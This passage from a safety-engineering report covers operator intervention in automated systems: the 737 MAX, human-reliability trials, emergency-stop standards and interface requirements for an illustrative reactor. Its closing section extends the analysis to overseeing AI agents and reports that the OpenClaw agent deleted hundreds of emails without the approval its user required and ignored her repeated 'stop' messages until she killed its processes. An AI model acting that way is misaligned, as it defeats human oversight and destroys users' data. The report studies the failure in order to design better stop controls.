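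The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules and approves designs. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond appropriately to failures. To rely on this assumption, manufacturers had to show, among other things, that their controls and warnings minimised crew errors. A flight-test guide also assumed that a pilot who felt unusually heavy control forces would take "immediate action" to relieve them. Manufacturers supported such assumptions with analysis and simulator tests with pilots, but had no standard method for checking them.

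The four industries' rules would treat the illustrative reactor very differently. Only one set is meant for chemical plants, so applying the other three to the reactor is only a way of comparing the rules.

| Rule | Credit with the local panel and old policy? | Credit with the control-room button and new policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fire guidance: twice the demonstrated time | No: 8 minutes for a 6-minute response | Barely: 8 minutes for a 4-minute response |
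| Process-plant convention: at least 10 minutes | No | No |
| ISO 26262: at least 90% succeed, for class C2 | No: 57% succeed | No: 85% succeed |
| Aircraft guidance before 2019: an appropriate response to a clear warning | Possibly | Probably |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the earlier 737, and they tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically tilted the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, it acted again five seconds later. To keep it off, they had to use two cutout switches on the console between them.

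Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". The NTSB found that this rested on four assumptions about pilots:

- They would readily recognise the problem and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately relieve the extra force on the controls, for example by re-trimming.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

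A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. It also reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. FAA rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

Boeing tested the pilots' response in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser at the speed and for the time that MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and could feel the control column getting heavier. But Boeing did not simulate the faults that could activate MCAS, such as a bad sensor, so the pilots saw none of the other warnings that a bad sensor would produce. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator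 and the rating stayed the same.

Three crews then met the problem in service. On each flight, the left sensor gave a reading that was far too high.

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first accident | Countered several activations, noticed the automatic trim, and used the cutout switches; switched the trim back on, saw the problem return, and cut it out again | Landed safely |
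| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered more than 20 activations in six minutes with the trim switches, but the last few only partly | All 189 people on board died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Countered the first activation partly, then used the cutout switches while the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down; the switches were apparently back on shortly before the crash | All 157 people on board died |

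The bad sensor also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' response. *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB*, AIN's 2019 report on the findings, quotes NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt as saying that the crews did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

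In fault-tree terms, the sensor was a common cause, like the network fault in the illustrative reactor. The sensor both created the hazard and made the human safeguard less likely to work. Boeing's simulator tests showed how pilots responded to a moving stabiliser, but the safety assessment needed data on how they would respond when a false stall warning and conflicting instruments accompanied the movement.

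In both accidents, the crew intervened but did not make the aircraft safe. The Lion Air crew repeatedly made a correct adjustment, and each one gained them a few seconds. The Ethiopian crew found the right switches, but using them left the aircraft out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. An analysis limited to whether pilots would respond could have missed both failures.

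In November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms of a bad sensor and told pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position. The directive did not prevent the second accident, in which the Ethiopian crew crashed four months later.

The evidence against Boeing's assumptions has some limits. The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports, and it acknowledged that training and experience also affect how pilots respond. One of the three crews recovered, but it needed several activations to work out what was happening, while Boeing had assumed an immediate response.

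In seven recommendations to the FAA, the NTSB said that Boeing should reassess the MAX with all possible alerts in mind, and that other manufacturers should do the same for their airliners. It said the FAA should warn foreign regulators, develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. The FAA should also set design standards for systems that show pilots which action matters most, and then require such systems.

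Before the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle is high, and never moves the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot counter it with the column. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that reformed aircraft certification, including the treatment of human factors. Starting two years later, the law barred the FAA from approving new airliners unless their alerting systems help crews prioritise their actions. In 2022, Congress exempted the two MAX versions then awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing add other safety features. The FAA revised its main system-safety rule in 2024 and replaced guidance that dated from 1988. The software changes are probably the most valuable, because they make the aircraft's safety depend much less on pilots diagnosing a problem quickly.

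### Testing human reliability estimates

The NTSB pointed out that in 2002 the FAA and the industry had found no available method for evaluating the probability of human error with a particular aircraft design. Nuclear analysts have such methods, and researchers have compared the methods' predictions with what crews did in simulators.

In the best-known comparison of human reliability methods, the International HRA Empirical Study, 14 crews handled simulated emergencies at a research centre in Halden, Norway. Analysts used the methods to predict how the crews would do, without seeing the results. Their estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more, and several were too optimistic about the hardest actions. In a later study with crews from an American plant, more than one team used the same method, and their estimates still differed considerably.

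Xing and colleagues developed their version of IDHEAS, which includes a decision tree for reluctance, partly to reduce those differences. *Testing the Internal At-Power Application of the IDHEAS HRA Method* (Liao, Morrow and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial of it. Four recruited teams of two or three analysts took part, two teams from the industry and two from the NRC, and the project's own staff acted as a fifth. None of the recruited analysts had helped to develop the method. The recruited teams attended a two-day workshop, received the same information and could interview the same operator.

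Each team estimated the probability that a crew would fail at each of five actions. The first two actions came from the American simulator study, and the other three came from a real electrical fire at a nuclear plant.

| Action | Time allowed | Highest estimate ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a steam generator with a burst tube and control the pressure | About 3 hours | About 100 |
| Start feed-and-bleed cooling when an instrument falsely shows that feedwater is flowing | 45 minutes | About 10 |
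| Reopen a valve to restore cooling to the reactor coolant pumps' seals | About 19 minutes | About 10 |
| Stop the pumps before their seals fail | About 19 minutes | About 10 |
| Reduce the reactor's pressure after the seals have failed | At least 2 hours | About 1,000 |

The teams agreed that the burst tube was the easiest case. Before using the method's numbers, they gave the probabilities they expected for it, and these were all within a factor of ten. The estimates they then got using the method spread over a factor of about 100. One team's estimate was much higher than the rest, partly because that team gave weight to a type of failure that the others thought unlikely.

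For feed-and-bleed, all five teams picked the same main type of failure, but three got a probability about ten times higher than the other two because the teams chose neighbouring branches on the same decision tree. One of the three had misread some of the conditions. In another case, a team counted the effect of a missing signal twice. Teams also made different assumptions about which procedure a crew would follow and about its chances of correcting a mistake.

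Two teams gave about the same probability for the failure to stop the pumps but disagreed on the main reason for it. A manager who compared only the probabilities would have thought that the teams agreed, and might have chosen the wrong remedy.

Liao and colleagues could compare the estimates with real crews only for the first two actions. All but one of the estimates fell within the range that the simulator results allowed, and the exception was slightly too low. This is weak support, because the range was very wide and came from a small number of crews, none of whom failed. The trial also left out the method's analysis of uncertainty in response times, which matters most for a late intervention, and its treatment of dependence between failures, which matters most when two people fail together.

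The results were preliminary. The researchers, some of whom had helped develop the method, acknowledged that they had no strong evidence of consistency between analysts. Most teams needed about 38 hours for each action, although the analysts expected this to drop to 16 to 24 hours with practice.

The trial also showed a strength of the method. Because each team had to record its reasoning in the same format, Liao and colleagues could usually find exactly where two estimates diverged. The teams also said that the process gave them a thorough understanding of each scenario, which may be more useful than the probability estimate to someone designing a control panel.

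### What the probabilities can decide

If competent teams' estimates can differ by a factor of ten, a single estimate cannot show that a plant just meets a safety target. The company in the example tolerates one burst in fifty years. With one cooling fault every ten years, and leaving out the network fault, it can accept an operator who fails up to 20% of the time. The redesigned reactor's figure of 15% meets that limit. But if 15% were the middle of a tenfold range of estimates, the highest would be about 45%, and the team that produced it would conclude that the plant had missed its target.

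The estimate matters much less if the plant adds a safeguard that doesn't depend on the operator. Suppose an independent automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred. Even if the operator failed every time, the vessel would burst only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year. That is well within the limit, so the company could justify its decision without settling how reliable the operator is.

Defenders of rough figures reply that engineers mostly use them to choose between designs, and that the figures don't need to be accurate for this because many errors affect both designs equally. An analyst who is too pessimistic about operators will be too pessimistic about both the old panel and the new button, and will probably still rank them correctly. Without a rough figure, engineers often rely on an unstated guess, which nobody can check. These arguments are good enough to justify calculating the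 figures.

It works less well when two remedies act on different kinds of failure. In the fault tree, the control-room button lowered the reactor operator's chance of failure by 0.15, and the end of penalties for false alarms lowered it by 0.11, so the button looked like the better purchase. Those results assumed that operators withhold the quench 20% of the time under the old policy. If the true figure is 40%, and the new policy still brings it down to 5%, the order reverses:

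| Change to the reactor | Chance of failure if 20% withhold | Chance of failure if 40% withhold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Button only | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| New policy only | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A twofold error in one input is enough to change the choice, and the analysts in the trial differed by much more than that. All the teams identified the easiest action, but two teams' estimates for all five actions fell within a factor of about ten, which is no wider than the disagreement between teams about most individual actions. Rankings based on such figures are probably reliable for the easiest and hardest actions but doubtful for those in between.

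Before choosing between the button and the policy, the company should find out more about how often its operators would hold back. If it can afford both, it doesn't need to know, because together they give the lowest chance of failure whether operators hold back often or rarely.

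## How do the findings become a specification for the control interface?

The company turns its findings about how the operator may fail into a functional specification for the people who build the control panel. This document states what the interface must do in terms that somebody can test. Two engineers could disagree about whether a panel meets the requirement "The operator shall be able to intervene in good time", so a better requirement sets a limit they can measure, such as "The quench shall take effect within 60 seconds of the operator pressing the button".

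### Options to try before a better panel

Designers should ask more of the operator only as a last resort. Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, they remove hazards first, then add guards and automatic protection, and rely on warnings and instructions only for the risk that remains.

In the example reactor, designers could remove the hazard by feeding the ingredient so slowly that it reacts as fast as it enters. The vessel would then never hold enough unreacted material to burst it, even without cooling, but each batch would take longer.

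The next option is to automate the stop. The reactor's alarm sounds about once a year, and nine times in ten it is false. A system that quenched the batch at every alarm would cost the plant about 200,000 dollars a year, mostly in good batches lost to false alarms. That is less than the 430,000 dollars a year the plant can expect to lose to bursts with its old panel. A system that only stopped the feed would cost about 5,000 dollars a year, so it is the obvious one to install first.

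Automatic protection responds only to what its sensors measure. It might miss coolant that flows but is too warm, or a sensor stuck at a normal reading. An operator might notice either problem, so operators still need their own controls. The figures below exclude automatic protection to show what those controls contribute by themselves.

### Interrupting the automation for a while

Schmidt and Herrmann (2017), in *Intervention User Interfaces*, argue that people and autonomous systems have to share control, and that ordinary user interfaces handle this poorly. They propose a kind of interface for temporary interventions. A driver might use it, for example, to pause an automatic parking manoeuvre while a group of children walks past, and then let the car carry on. Such an interface would give the reactor's operator a middle option between destroying the batch and letting it run.

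Herrmann illustrates the advantage with the automatic brake assistant in trucks, which is meant to prevent rear-end collisions. When a car joins the motorway just in front of a truck, the assistant may brake although the driver doesn't want it to. Some drivers therefore switch it off near junctions and occasionally forget to switch it back on. Herrmann suggests a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it switches back on and signals that it has done so. The truck would still be unprotected briefly, where cars cut in, but no longer for the rest of the journey.

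Herrmann sorts temporary interventions into six levels by the mental effort they take, which depends mainly on how much planning they need.

| Level | What the person does | Herrmann's example | In the illustrative reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the process, then lets it resume | Pausing the parking manoeuvre | Holding the feed |
| 2 | Takes over detailed control for a while | Driving by hand past a construction site | Setting the feed rate by hand |
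| 3 | Changes a setting or rule for a while | Reducing speed through beautiful scenery | Lowering the temperature limit for this batch |
| 4 | Makes a change to see what happens | Raising an alarm threshold on a heating system | Slowing the feed to see whether the temperature follows |
| 5 | Changes a setting for a future period | Cutting back garden watering for some days | Limiting the feed on tonight's batches during a pump repair |
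| 6 | Changes several linked processes | Delaying several appliances until the sun is out | Slowing two reactors that share a coolant supply |

Level 1 seems by far the most suitable for an emergency that allows eight minutes. The operator makes one decision at the start and another about when to resume. Levels 4 to 6 suit an operator with time to watch the results, and she would take longer to decide if the interface offered all six levels during an alarm.

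Herrmann also lists requirements for the interface:

- The person can easily find out whether and how to intervene, and what the effects would be, without having to remember the system's earlier state.
- Everyone affected can tell when an intervention begins and ends, and who controls what in the meantime.
- The controls are as quick to reach and as easy to use as an emergency stop.
- The person can end the intervention quickly and undo its effects where necessary.
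- The system records each intervention and its effects, and staff can add their reasons.
- The person can choose among the levels that make sense for the application.
- The person can correct just the part that has gone wrong, whether that is the sensing, the decision or the action.

These requirements are sensible, and several restate long-established rules of interface design. But Herrmann says that no empirical study has derived such requirements, and that the six levels come from a theory of how people plan their actions, not from experiments. He knows of single features, such as the party mode on a heating system, but of no complete interface designed this way. He also expects laboratory studies to be difficult, because people intervene in exceptional situations that researchers cannot easily reproduce. The assumption that people who are reluctant to make an expensive stop will readily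 use a cheap interruption therefore remains untested.

### What the emergency-stop standards require

Under ISO 13850, one of two standards that govern emergency stops on machines, a single human action must start the stop, and the stop must override every other function. The control stays latched until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine by itself. Designers may not use an emergency stop in place of other safeguards.

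IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

Holding the reactor's feed most resembles a category 2 stop, because the controller, stirrer and cooling circuit stay live and the batch can continue. Under these rules a feed hold could not serve as an emergency stop, so a plant that adds one still needs the quench. The quench should override a hold, and the two controls should look different. The hold button should avoid red on a yellow background, the standard colours for an emergency stop.

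Both standards are for machinery and should be applied to other equipment, such as a chemical reactor, only with care. Most machines are safe once they stop moving, but cutting all power to a reactor would also stop the stirrer and the coolant pump, which could turn a minor fault into a runaway reaction. The specification should therefore list the conditions that make the reactor safe: the feed is off, the stirrer is on, and either the cooling works or the batch is full of cold liquid.

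Herrmann contrasts the two kinds of control by how much disruption they cause. An emergency stop may cause an expensive interruption and an awkward restart, so people tend to let the process run or find unofficial ways around the problem. Emergency-stop standards make the button easy to find and press, but they can't make the interruption less expensive or the restart easier.

### Hazards that a temporary intervention creates

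Someone who interrupts an automated process changes who controls it, and other people may not know. Herrmann warns of risks if they cannot tell whether an intervention is still active. In the reactor, an operator might hold the feed just before her shift ends. Her replacement sees a quiet vessel, assumes the batch is between stages, and restarts the feed while the cooling is still off.

How a hold ends matters just as much. A timer suits the truck because the automation is the safeguard and should come back even if the driver forgets about it. In the reactor, the automation keeps feeding an uncooled vessel. If the hold expired after ten minutes with the cooling still off, the emergency would start again, possibly with nobody watching. Herrmann's definition allows an intervention to end after a set time or a particular event, and the reactor's hold should end after an event. The feed should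 restart only when the coolant is flowing again and the operator has confirmed that she wants it to.

A hold may also be ineffective because of the ingredient already in the vessel. An operator who believes it has worked may delay the quench. A second alarm could prompt the operator to quench if the temperature isn't falling two minutes after the hold.

Physical controls could reduce some of this confusion. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that screens and menus have weakened the link between what operators do and what they can see of the system's state. One example is the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, whose steering and throttle controls were inside touchscreen menus. The paper proposes buttons and switches that both the person and the automation can move. A button that stays down during a hold and pops up when it ends would show the next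 operator whether the hold is still active.

Other parts of their proposal look riskier for emergency controls. They suggest buttons that hide or resist when the system classifies an action as unsafe, and a cover that opens over a chemical plant's emergency stop when conditions become unstable. Both work only if the system classifies the situation correctly. In the warm-up scenario, where the controller restarted halfway through a batch, it would have treated the missing coolant flow as normal and kept the cover closed when the operator needed the button. A moving cover might be a helpful extra signal, but the operator should always be able to open it herself. Goedicke and colleagues have built early prototypes but have not yet shown that such controls work better.

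### From each finding to a requirement

For the illustrative reactor, the main findings lead to these requirements. The limits are invented, like the plant.

| Finding | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Late: 24% of quenches take effect too late | A quench button at the operator's desk. The quench takes effect within 8 minutes of the alarm in at least 95% of responses, and within 1 minute of the button press | Time the plant's part with a harmless liquid; time the operators in unannounced trials |
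| Withheld: 20% of operators who notice the problem keep the batch | A reversible feed hold that costs no more than 5,000 dollars | Hold the feed on a real batch and measure the loss |
| Ineffective: the operator thinks that she has stopped the feed or the reaction, and she hasn't | The measured feed flow appears within 10 seconds of a hold or quench, with an alarm if it is not zero; the temperature trend stays on display | Jam the feed valve open and press "hold" |
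| One network fault stops the cooling and disables both controls | The alarm, hold, quench and flow display use a circuit independent of the network | Disconnect the network and operate all four |
| The warm-up screen hides the feed | The feed rate and coolant flow appear in every operating mode | Restart the controller mid-batch in a simulator |
| Missed: 5% of operators do not pick out the alarm | The alarm has a sound that the plant uses for nothing else | Play it among a dozen routine alarms |

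Each requirement should cite the finding behind it, for example by its row in the extended FMEA. An engineer who later wants to save money by moving the hold back onto the network can then see why it has a separate circuit.

To prevent late interventions, the time limit has to cover the person and the plant together. With the new button, a typical response takes 4 minutes, and 95% of responses finish within 7.7 minutes, which just meets the requirement. If the cold liquid took two minutes to work instead of one, the typical response would take 5 minutes and the chance of being late would rise from 0.04 to 0.12. A specification that covered only the button could leave out this delay, because the extra minute comes from the pipework.

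**Withheld interventions.** As calculated earlier, a feed hold that costs 5,000 dollars and works as often as a quench lowers the plant's threshold for acting from 0.027 to about 0.0007, so it is worth acting on a much weaker suspicion.

The operator's own loss may not fall in the same proportion, because she still has to explain why she interrupted production. If she counts a quench as a loss of 1 and a hold as 0.05, twice the plant's cost ratio, her threshold falls from 0.27 to about 0.013. One alarm in ten is real, which is above that threshold, so she would hold the feed at every alarm.

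This conclusion holds even with quite large errors. She would still act if she counted the hold as 0.3, which would put her threshold at 0.08. If she counted it as 0.05 but a hold saved the vessel only three times in ten, her threshold would be about 0.03.

The hold might also give the operator more time. If stopping the feed moved the point of no return from minute 10 to minute 14, she would have 12 minutes after the alarm to complete a quench. Her chance of being late would then fall from 0.24 to 0.04, even with the old panel. Chemists would have to confirm the extra four minutes before anyone wrote them into a specification.

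**Ineffective interventions.** The display must show what the equipment did, which may differ from what it was told to do. At Three Mile Island, a panel light went out when the control system ordered a relief valve to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had shut, but it had stuck open. A "feed stopped" message should therefore depend on a flow meter in the chemical reactor's feed pipe. Even an accurate reading of zero shows only that no more ingredient is entering, so the operator also needs the temperature trend.

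The flow display should be on the same independent circuit as the alarm and the controls. Otherwise, a shared network fault could leave the operator with a working button but a blank screen, and she might waste time pressing the button again or walking to the old panel.

Some requirements conflict. A cover or a "confirm?" message would prevent accidental presses but slow down deliberate ones, and the message would also give a hesitant operator another chance to back out. One compromise is to put a simple hinged cover on the quench button, since an accidental quench ruins a batch, and leave the hold button uncovered.

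### Authority and blame

Permission to stop the reactor has to come from the operator's organisation, because an interface cannot provide it. Herrmann says that many employees will dare to reject an AI system's output only if their organisation protects or encourages such decisions. He wants managers to set out who may intervene and under what conditions, and to train and support the people who do.

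The plant can write this down alongside the technical requirements:

- Any operator on shift may hold the feed or quench the batch without asking permission.
- Production targets and bonuses leave out batches lost in response to the alarm.
- Someone outside the production department reviews every alarm, including those at which nobody acted.

These rules are harder to test than a flow meter, but an auditor could ask operators in private whom they would call before quenching and check what happened to the last few people who stopped a batch. If operators say they would call the manager first, the written rule has not changed what they do.

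Protection from blame matters most for the quench, because quenching ruins the batch. An operator may be willing to hold the feed but still dread quenching when the hold fails. She will have better evidence by then, since a temperature that keeps rising after the feed has stopped is more worrying than the first alarm, but she may have very little time.

Keeping records could undermine this protection. Herrmann wants staff to note why they intervened, so that colleagues can learn from it. If an operator expects her manager to use the notes against her, she will write as little as possible or avoid intervening. Sending the notes to the independent reviewer first would reduce the problem but not remove it.

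### A train driver's display

UNISIG, a group of signalling manufacturers, has done similar work for a real interface, the driver machine interface (DMI) of the European Train Control System (ETCS). The DMI shows drivers speed limits and other instructions on a screen in the cab, and ETCS can brake the train if they don't comply. *Functional Safety Analysis of ETCS DMI for ETCS Auxiliary Hazard* (2021) examines how failures of that screen and its inputs could cause accidents.

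The analysts began with five broad hazards. The display may fail to show something, show something it shouldn't, or show a wrong but believable value. It may also send the on-board computer a wrong command or lose one from the driver. The analysts divided these into specific failures and drew an event tree for most of them, with branches for whether the driver notices and whether other protection works.

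They then worked backwards from the accident to a requirement. One of the failures is a false command to isolate ETCS, which removes its protection although the driver never asked for that. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Assume that the false command occurs once an hour.
2. In the event tree, an accident follows only if two driver-related safeguards fail: noticing the change, and driving safely without the system's protection. Together they fail one time in 1,000, so there would be one accident every 1,000 hours.
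3. The acceptable rate for accidents that could kill several people is one in a billion hours, which is a million times lower.
4. The false command may therefore occur no more than once in a million hours.
5. The analysts set each limit from a single accident scenario, although several scenarios can add up. To allow for this they made every limit five times stricter, which gives once in five million hours.

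The estimate of human reliability thus sets a requirement for the equipment. When a supplier shows that its display meets the limit, it can't claim credit for an alert driver, because the analysts have already given that credit.

The weak point is the estimate of how often drivers fail. UNISIG assigned a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 to an action in a simple situation that training and procedures cover, and between 0.2 and 0.9 to one in a complex or pressing situation that they don't cover. The analysts did not believe anyone could determine such figures accurately. They found that driver actions and operating conditions dominated the results, but recommended no extra safety margin for this uncertainty because railway organisations had reviewed the figures. Review gives the figures some support, but estimates from different human reliability analysts often differ by a factor of ten. If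 drivers failed to cope with a false isolation command ten times as often as estimated, the limit would have to be ten times stricter.

Some failures leave the driver no time to recover. When a train needs to reverse out of danger in an emergency, the driver has to acknowledge a request on the screen. If the request doesn't appear, the driver may be unable to respond before the system brakes the train. The limit for this failure is fairly loose, at once in 5,000 hours, because such emergencies are very rare. A designer who considered only how badly the driver would cope might have set a much tighter limit.

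The study also produced requirements that don't depend on a probability. The driver must acknowledge any text message that matters for safety, such as a warning about an unprotected level crossing, or the train brakes. The control for isolating ETCS, the railway equivalent of the reactor's independent circuit, is separate from the screen and connects directly to the brake circuits, so its position takes precedence over whatever the screen shows.

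An acknowledgement doesn't prove that the driver has understood the message. UNISIG's analysts noted that a busy driver may acknowledge by reflex to avoid automatic braking. They saw a benefit in requests that specify exactly what is about to change, and in letting the driver look back at recent messages. These observations are among the document's most useful for designing an intervention, but they appear as notes, not formal requirements.

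The study does not quantify distraction and excludes the ergonomic design of the display, so a display could meet every failure rate in the study and still be hard to read. The study does include the harm from unnecessary stops, because a train that brakes unexpectedly can injure passengers, although the analysts consider this risk small.

### Finding faults in medical-device software

In *A Hazard Analysis Method for Systematic Identification of Safety Requirements*, Masci, Zhang and colleagues present a method for medical devices that deals more directly with screen design. They start from STPA and add 16 categories of interface problem that could lead someone to give an unsafe command. Four concern feedback, such as information that is missing or hard to pick out. Nine concern the user's understanding of the controls, including whether the controls respond promptly and whether the user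 can reverse an action. Three concern the manual.

The analyst checks each button and display against the categories and turns each problem into a requirement, often by stating that the problem must not happen. For example, the maker of a diabetes app had to recall it because turning the phone on its side could reset the recommended insulin dose. The corresponding requirement is that turning the phone must not change the recommended dose.

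Masci and colleagues tried the method on Gantry-2, an experimental radiotherapy machine that other researchers had already analysed with ordinary STPA. They examined the hazard that an operator starts treatment when no patient is ready, and found seven problems that the earlier analysis had not reported. For example, a warning might appear on the main console but not on the remote one, or disappear in some operating modes. The system might be slow to acknowledge the start button, so the operator presses it again and delivers the treatment twice. An automatic check that the patient is ready might be off by default and take several menus to switch on, so operators forget or don't bother to enable it.

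They derived eight requirements from the seven problems. These include that "patient not ready" alerts appear on all consoles, that the software refuses to start treatment until the patient is ready, and that every screen has a control for cancelling the start sequence. They wrote the requirements as logical statements and used PVS, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to show that a model of the machine satisfied them. For the alerts, they proved that the patient's status is visible when the machine is first switched on and that no permitted action can hide it. The status is therefore visible in every state the model can reach, and there are far more of these states than a tester could check by hand.

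The proof covers a simplified model, so engineers still have to show that the real software behaves the same way. In the model, "visible" means that the information is on the screen, whether or not anyone looks at it. The requirement for a prompt response is that the interface should react within "x seconds", with x left open. For a safety-critical control, engineers could set x by comparing the time available with the time required.

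The comparison with ordinary STPA is encouraging but not independent, because the method's developers carried out the second analysis knowing the results of the first. Still, the 16 categories would probably help with the reactor. An analyst who asked whether feedback is available in every mode would have a good chance of noticing that the warm-up screen hides the feed rate. None of the categories covers what the operator loses by using a control. The category about reversing actions comes closest, and it might lead someone to suggest a feed hold.

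One of the Gantry-2 requirements would be dangerous if a designer copied it carelessly. If the system wrongly registers the patient as not ready, refusing a command to start treatment is safe because the patient just waits, but if a system wrongly registers a reactor as being in warm-up, refusing a command to quench could destroy the vessel. A system can reasonably check a command that starts something dangerous before acting on it, but it should almost always carry out a command that stops it.

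### Testing with people who don't expect a fault

Engineers can verify many of the reactor's requirements without an operator, by disconnecting the network or jamming a valve, but these tests don't show whether an operator will notice the alarm, act on it, or act in time.

A trial should be unexpected for the operators, who should be doing ordinary work. Most of the alarms they hear should be false, as in the real plant. Each test fault should come with the other signals it would really produce, which Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX left out. The trial should continue until the reactor is safe, and should include a shift change during a hold and a brief dip in temperature during a quench.

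Simulator trials should also penalize operators for stopping needlessly. The plant could pay them for each batch they finish, deduct money for a needless quench, and deduct five times as much for a burst. This ratio matches the weights assumed for the reactor's operator. Money can't reproduce the fear of an explosion or an angry manager, but a trial without this penalty would probably make operators look more willing to intervene than they are.

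Such a trial could also test the assumption behind temporary interventions. Half the operators would have only the quench and half would also have the feed hold. If the hold works as intended, more operators will act, and sooner. It might instead lead them to put off the quench until it is too late, which the trial would also show. Herrmann's doubts about laboratory studies seem less serious here, since a simulator can reproduce a cooling failure as often as the researchers like.

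The plant would need 59 trials without a single late response to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of responses are in time. The redesigned reactor's true rate of late responses is about 4%, so it meets the requirement but would have less than a one in ten chance of passing that test. Measuring how long each response takes gives more information than counting passes and failures, because it distinguishes a quench that takes effect at 7.9 minutes, which is a warning, from one that takes effect at 3 minutes. The plant would still have to assume something about the shape of the distribution of response times.

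The plant can also rehearse a cheap intervention on real batches. An unannounced drill that led the operator to hold the feed would cost 5,000 dollars, compared with 200,000 for a quench. But drills are also false alarms. The plant has about one alarm a year, with a one in ten chance that it is real. Four drills a year would lower that chance to one in 50 (0.02), still just above the operator's threshold of 0.013 for a hold. Seven would lower it to one in 80 (0.0125), and she might reasonably stop responding. The plant would have to keep drills rare or reward people for responding to them.

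### Using the records

Once the interface is in service, the plant can use its records to check the assumptions behind the design. For each alarm, the plant should log when the alarm sounded, when anyone pressed a control, when the control took effect, when the feed resumed, and whether the fault was real. It should also log alarms that nobody acted on, because a list of interventions leaves out the cases where operators missed the alarm or chose not to act.

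Suppose the analysts estimate that 20% of operators hold back, and give that estimate the same weight as data from ten earlier alarms at which operators held back twice. At the next ten alarms, operators who have noticed the problem hold back six times. Combining the two sets gives 8 out of 20, which doubles the estimate to 40%. Before accepting that figure, the analysts should check how many of the six operators had good reason to think the alarm was false, because holding back from an obviously false alarm is weak evidence of what they would do in a real emergency.

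A plant that has one alarm a year will need ten years to record ten alarms. It would learn faster by pooling its records with those of similar plants, or by including results from drills and simulators and giving them less weight. It should also set a date for reviewing the estimates even if there have been no alarms, because staff, managers and bonus schemes change.

Records can also show that an intervention has become routine. Herrmann says that if truck drivers suspend the brake assistant at every motorway junction, someone should consider changing the assistant. If operators keep holding the feed at the same stage of a batch, the alarm setting or the feed programme probably needs to change. Engineers should first find out why the operators hold the feed, since they may be reacting to a real weakness in the cooling. Any change could alter the time available or the meaning of the alarm,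 so engineers would have to return to the hazard analysis and check the affected requirements.

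## Does the analysis carry over to AI agents?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task and carries it out by running code, editing files, sending email or making payments. Some agents ask a person to confirm every action, while others work through a task alone. Most of the reactor analysis applies to the people who supervise these agents. There is still a first usable sign of trouble and a point of no return, the supervisor may still have reasons to hold back, and the intervention can fail in the same four ways.

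| Failure | When a person supervises an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Missed | Among hundreds of routine log entries, she doesn't notice that the agent is deleting the wrong folder |
| Withheld | She sees an odd step but lets the agent go on, because stopping it would waste three hours of work |
| Late | She stops the agent after it has sent the payment |
| Ineffective | She closes the chat window, but the agent keeps running on another computer |

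The reactor's operator oversees one vessel, gets about one alarm a year and has eight minutes to respond. An AI agent may act every few seconds, and one person may supervise many agents. Agents can also take irreversible actions, and there may be no safe place to stop halfway through a task.

### An agent that its user could not stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tried to stop an agent that was clearing out her inbox. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini. She had told the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced her account and a screenshot of her messages on his blog.

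The agent started deleting anyway. At 6:00 pm she asked it what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, but it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there. The Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes a later message in which the agent said it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. People can usually recover email from the trash for a while, so the loss may not have been permanent.

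Yue noticed the problem and decided to act within a minute or so. Her messages did not stop the agent. Killing the processes stopped it, but by then it had already moved some emails. The Mac mini was like the reactor's local panel because it was the only control that worked and she had to run to it.

According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". If they were right, her longer messages may have reached the language model as ordinary conversation. A stop control that works only with exact wording is a poor one for a hurried user who doesn't know the wording.

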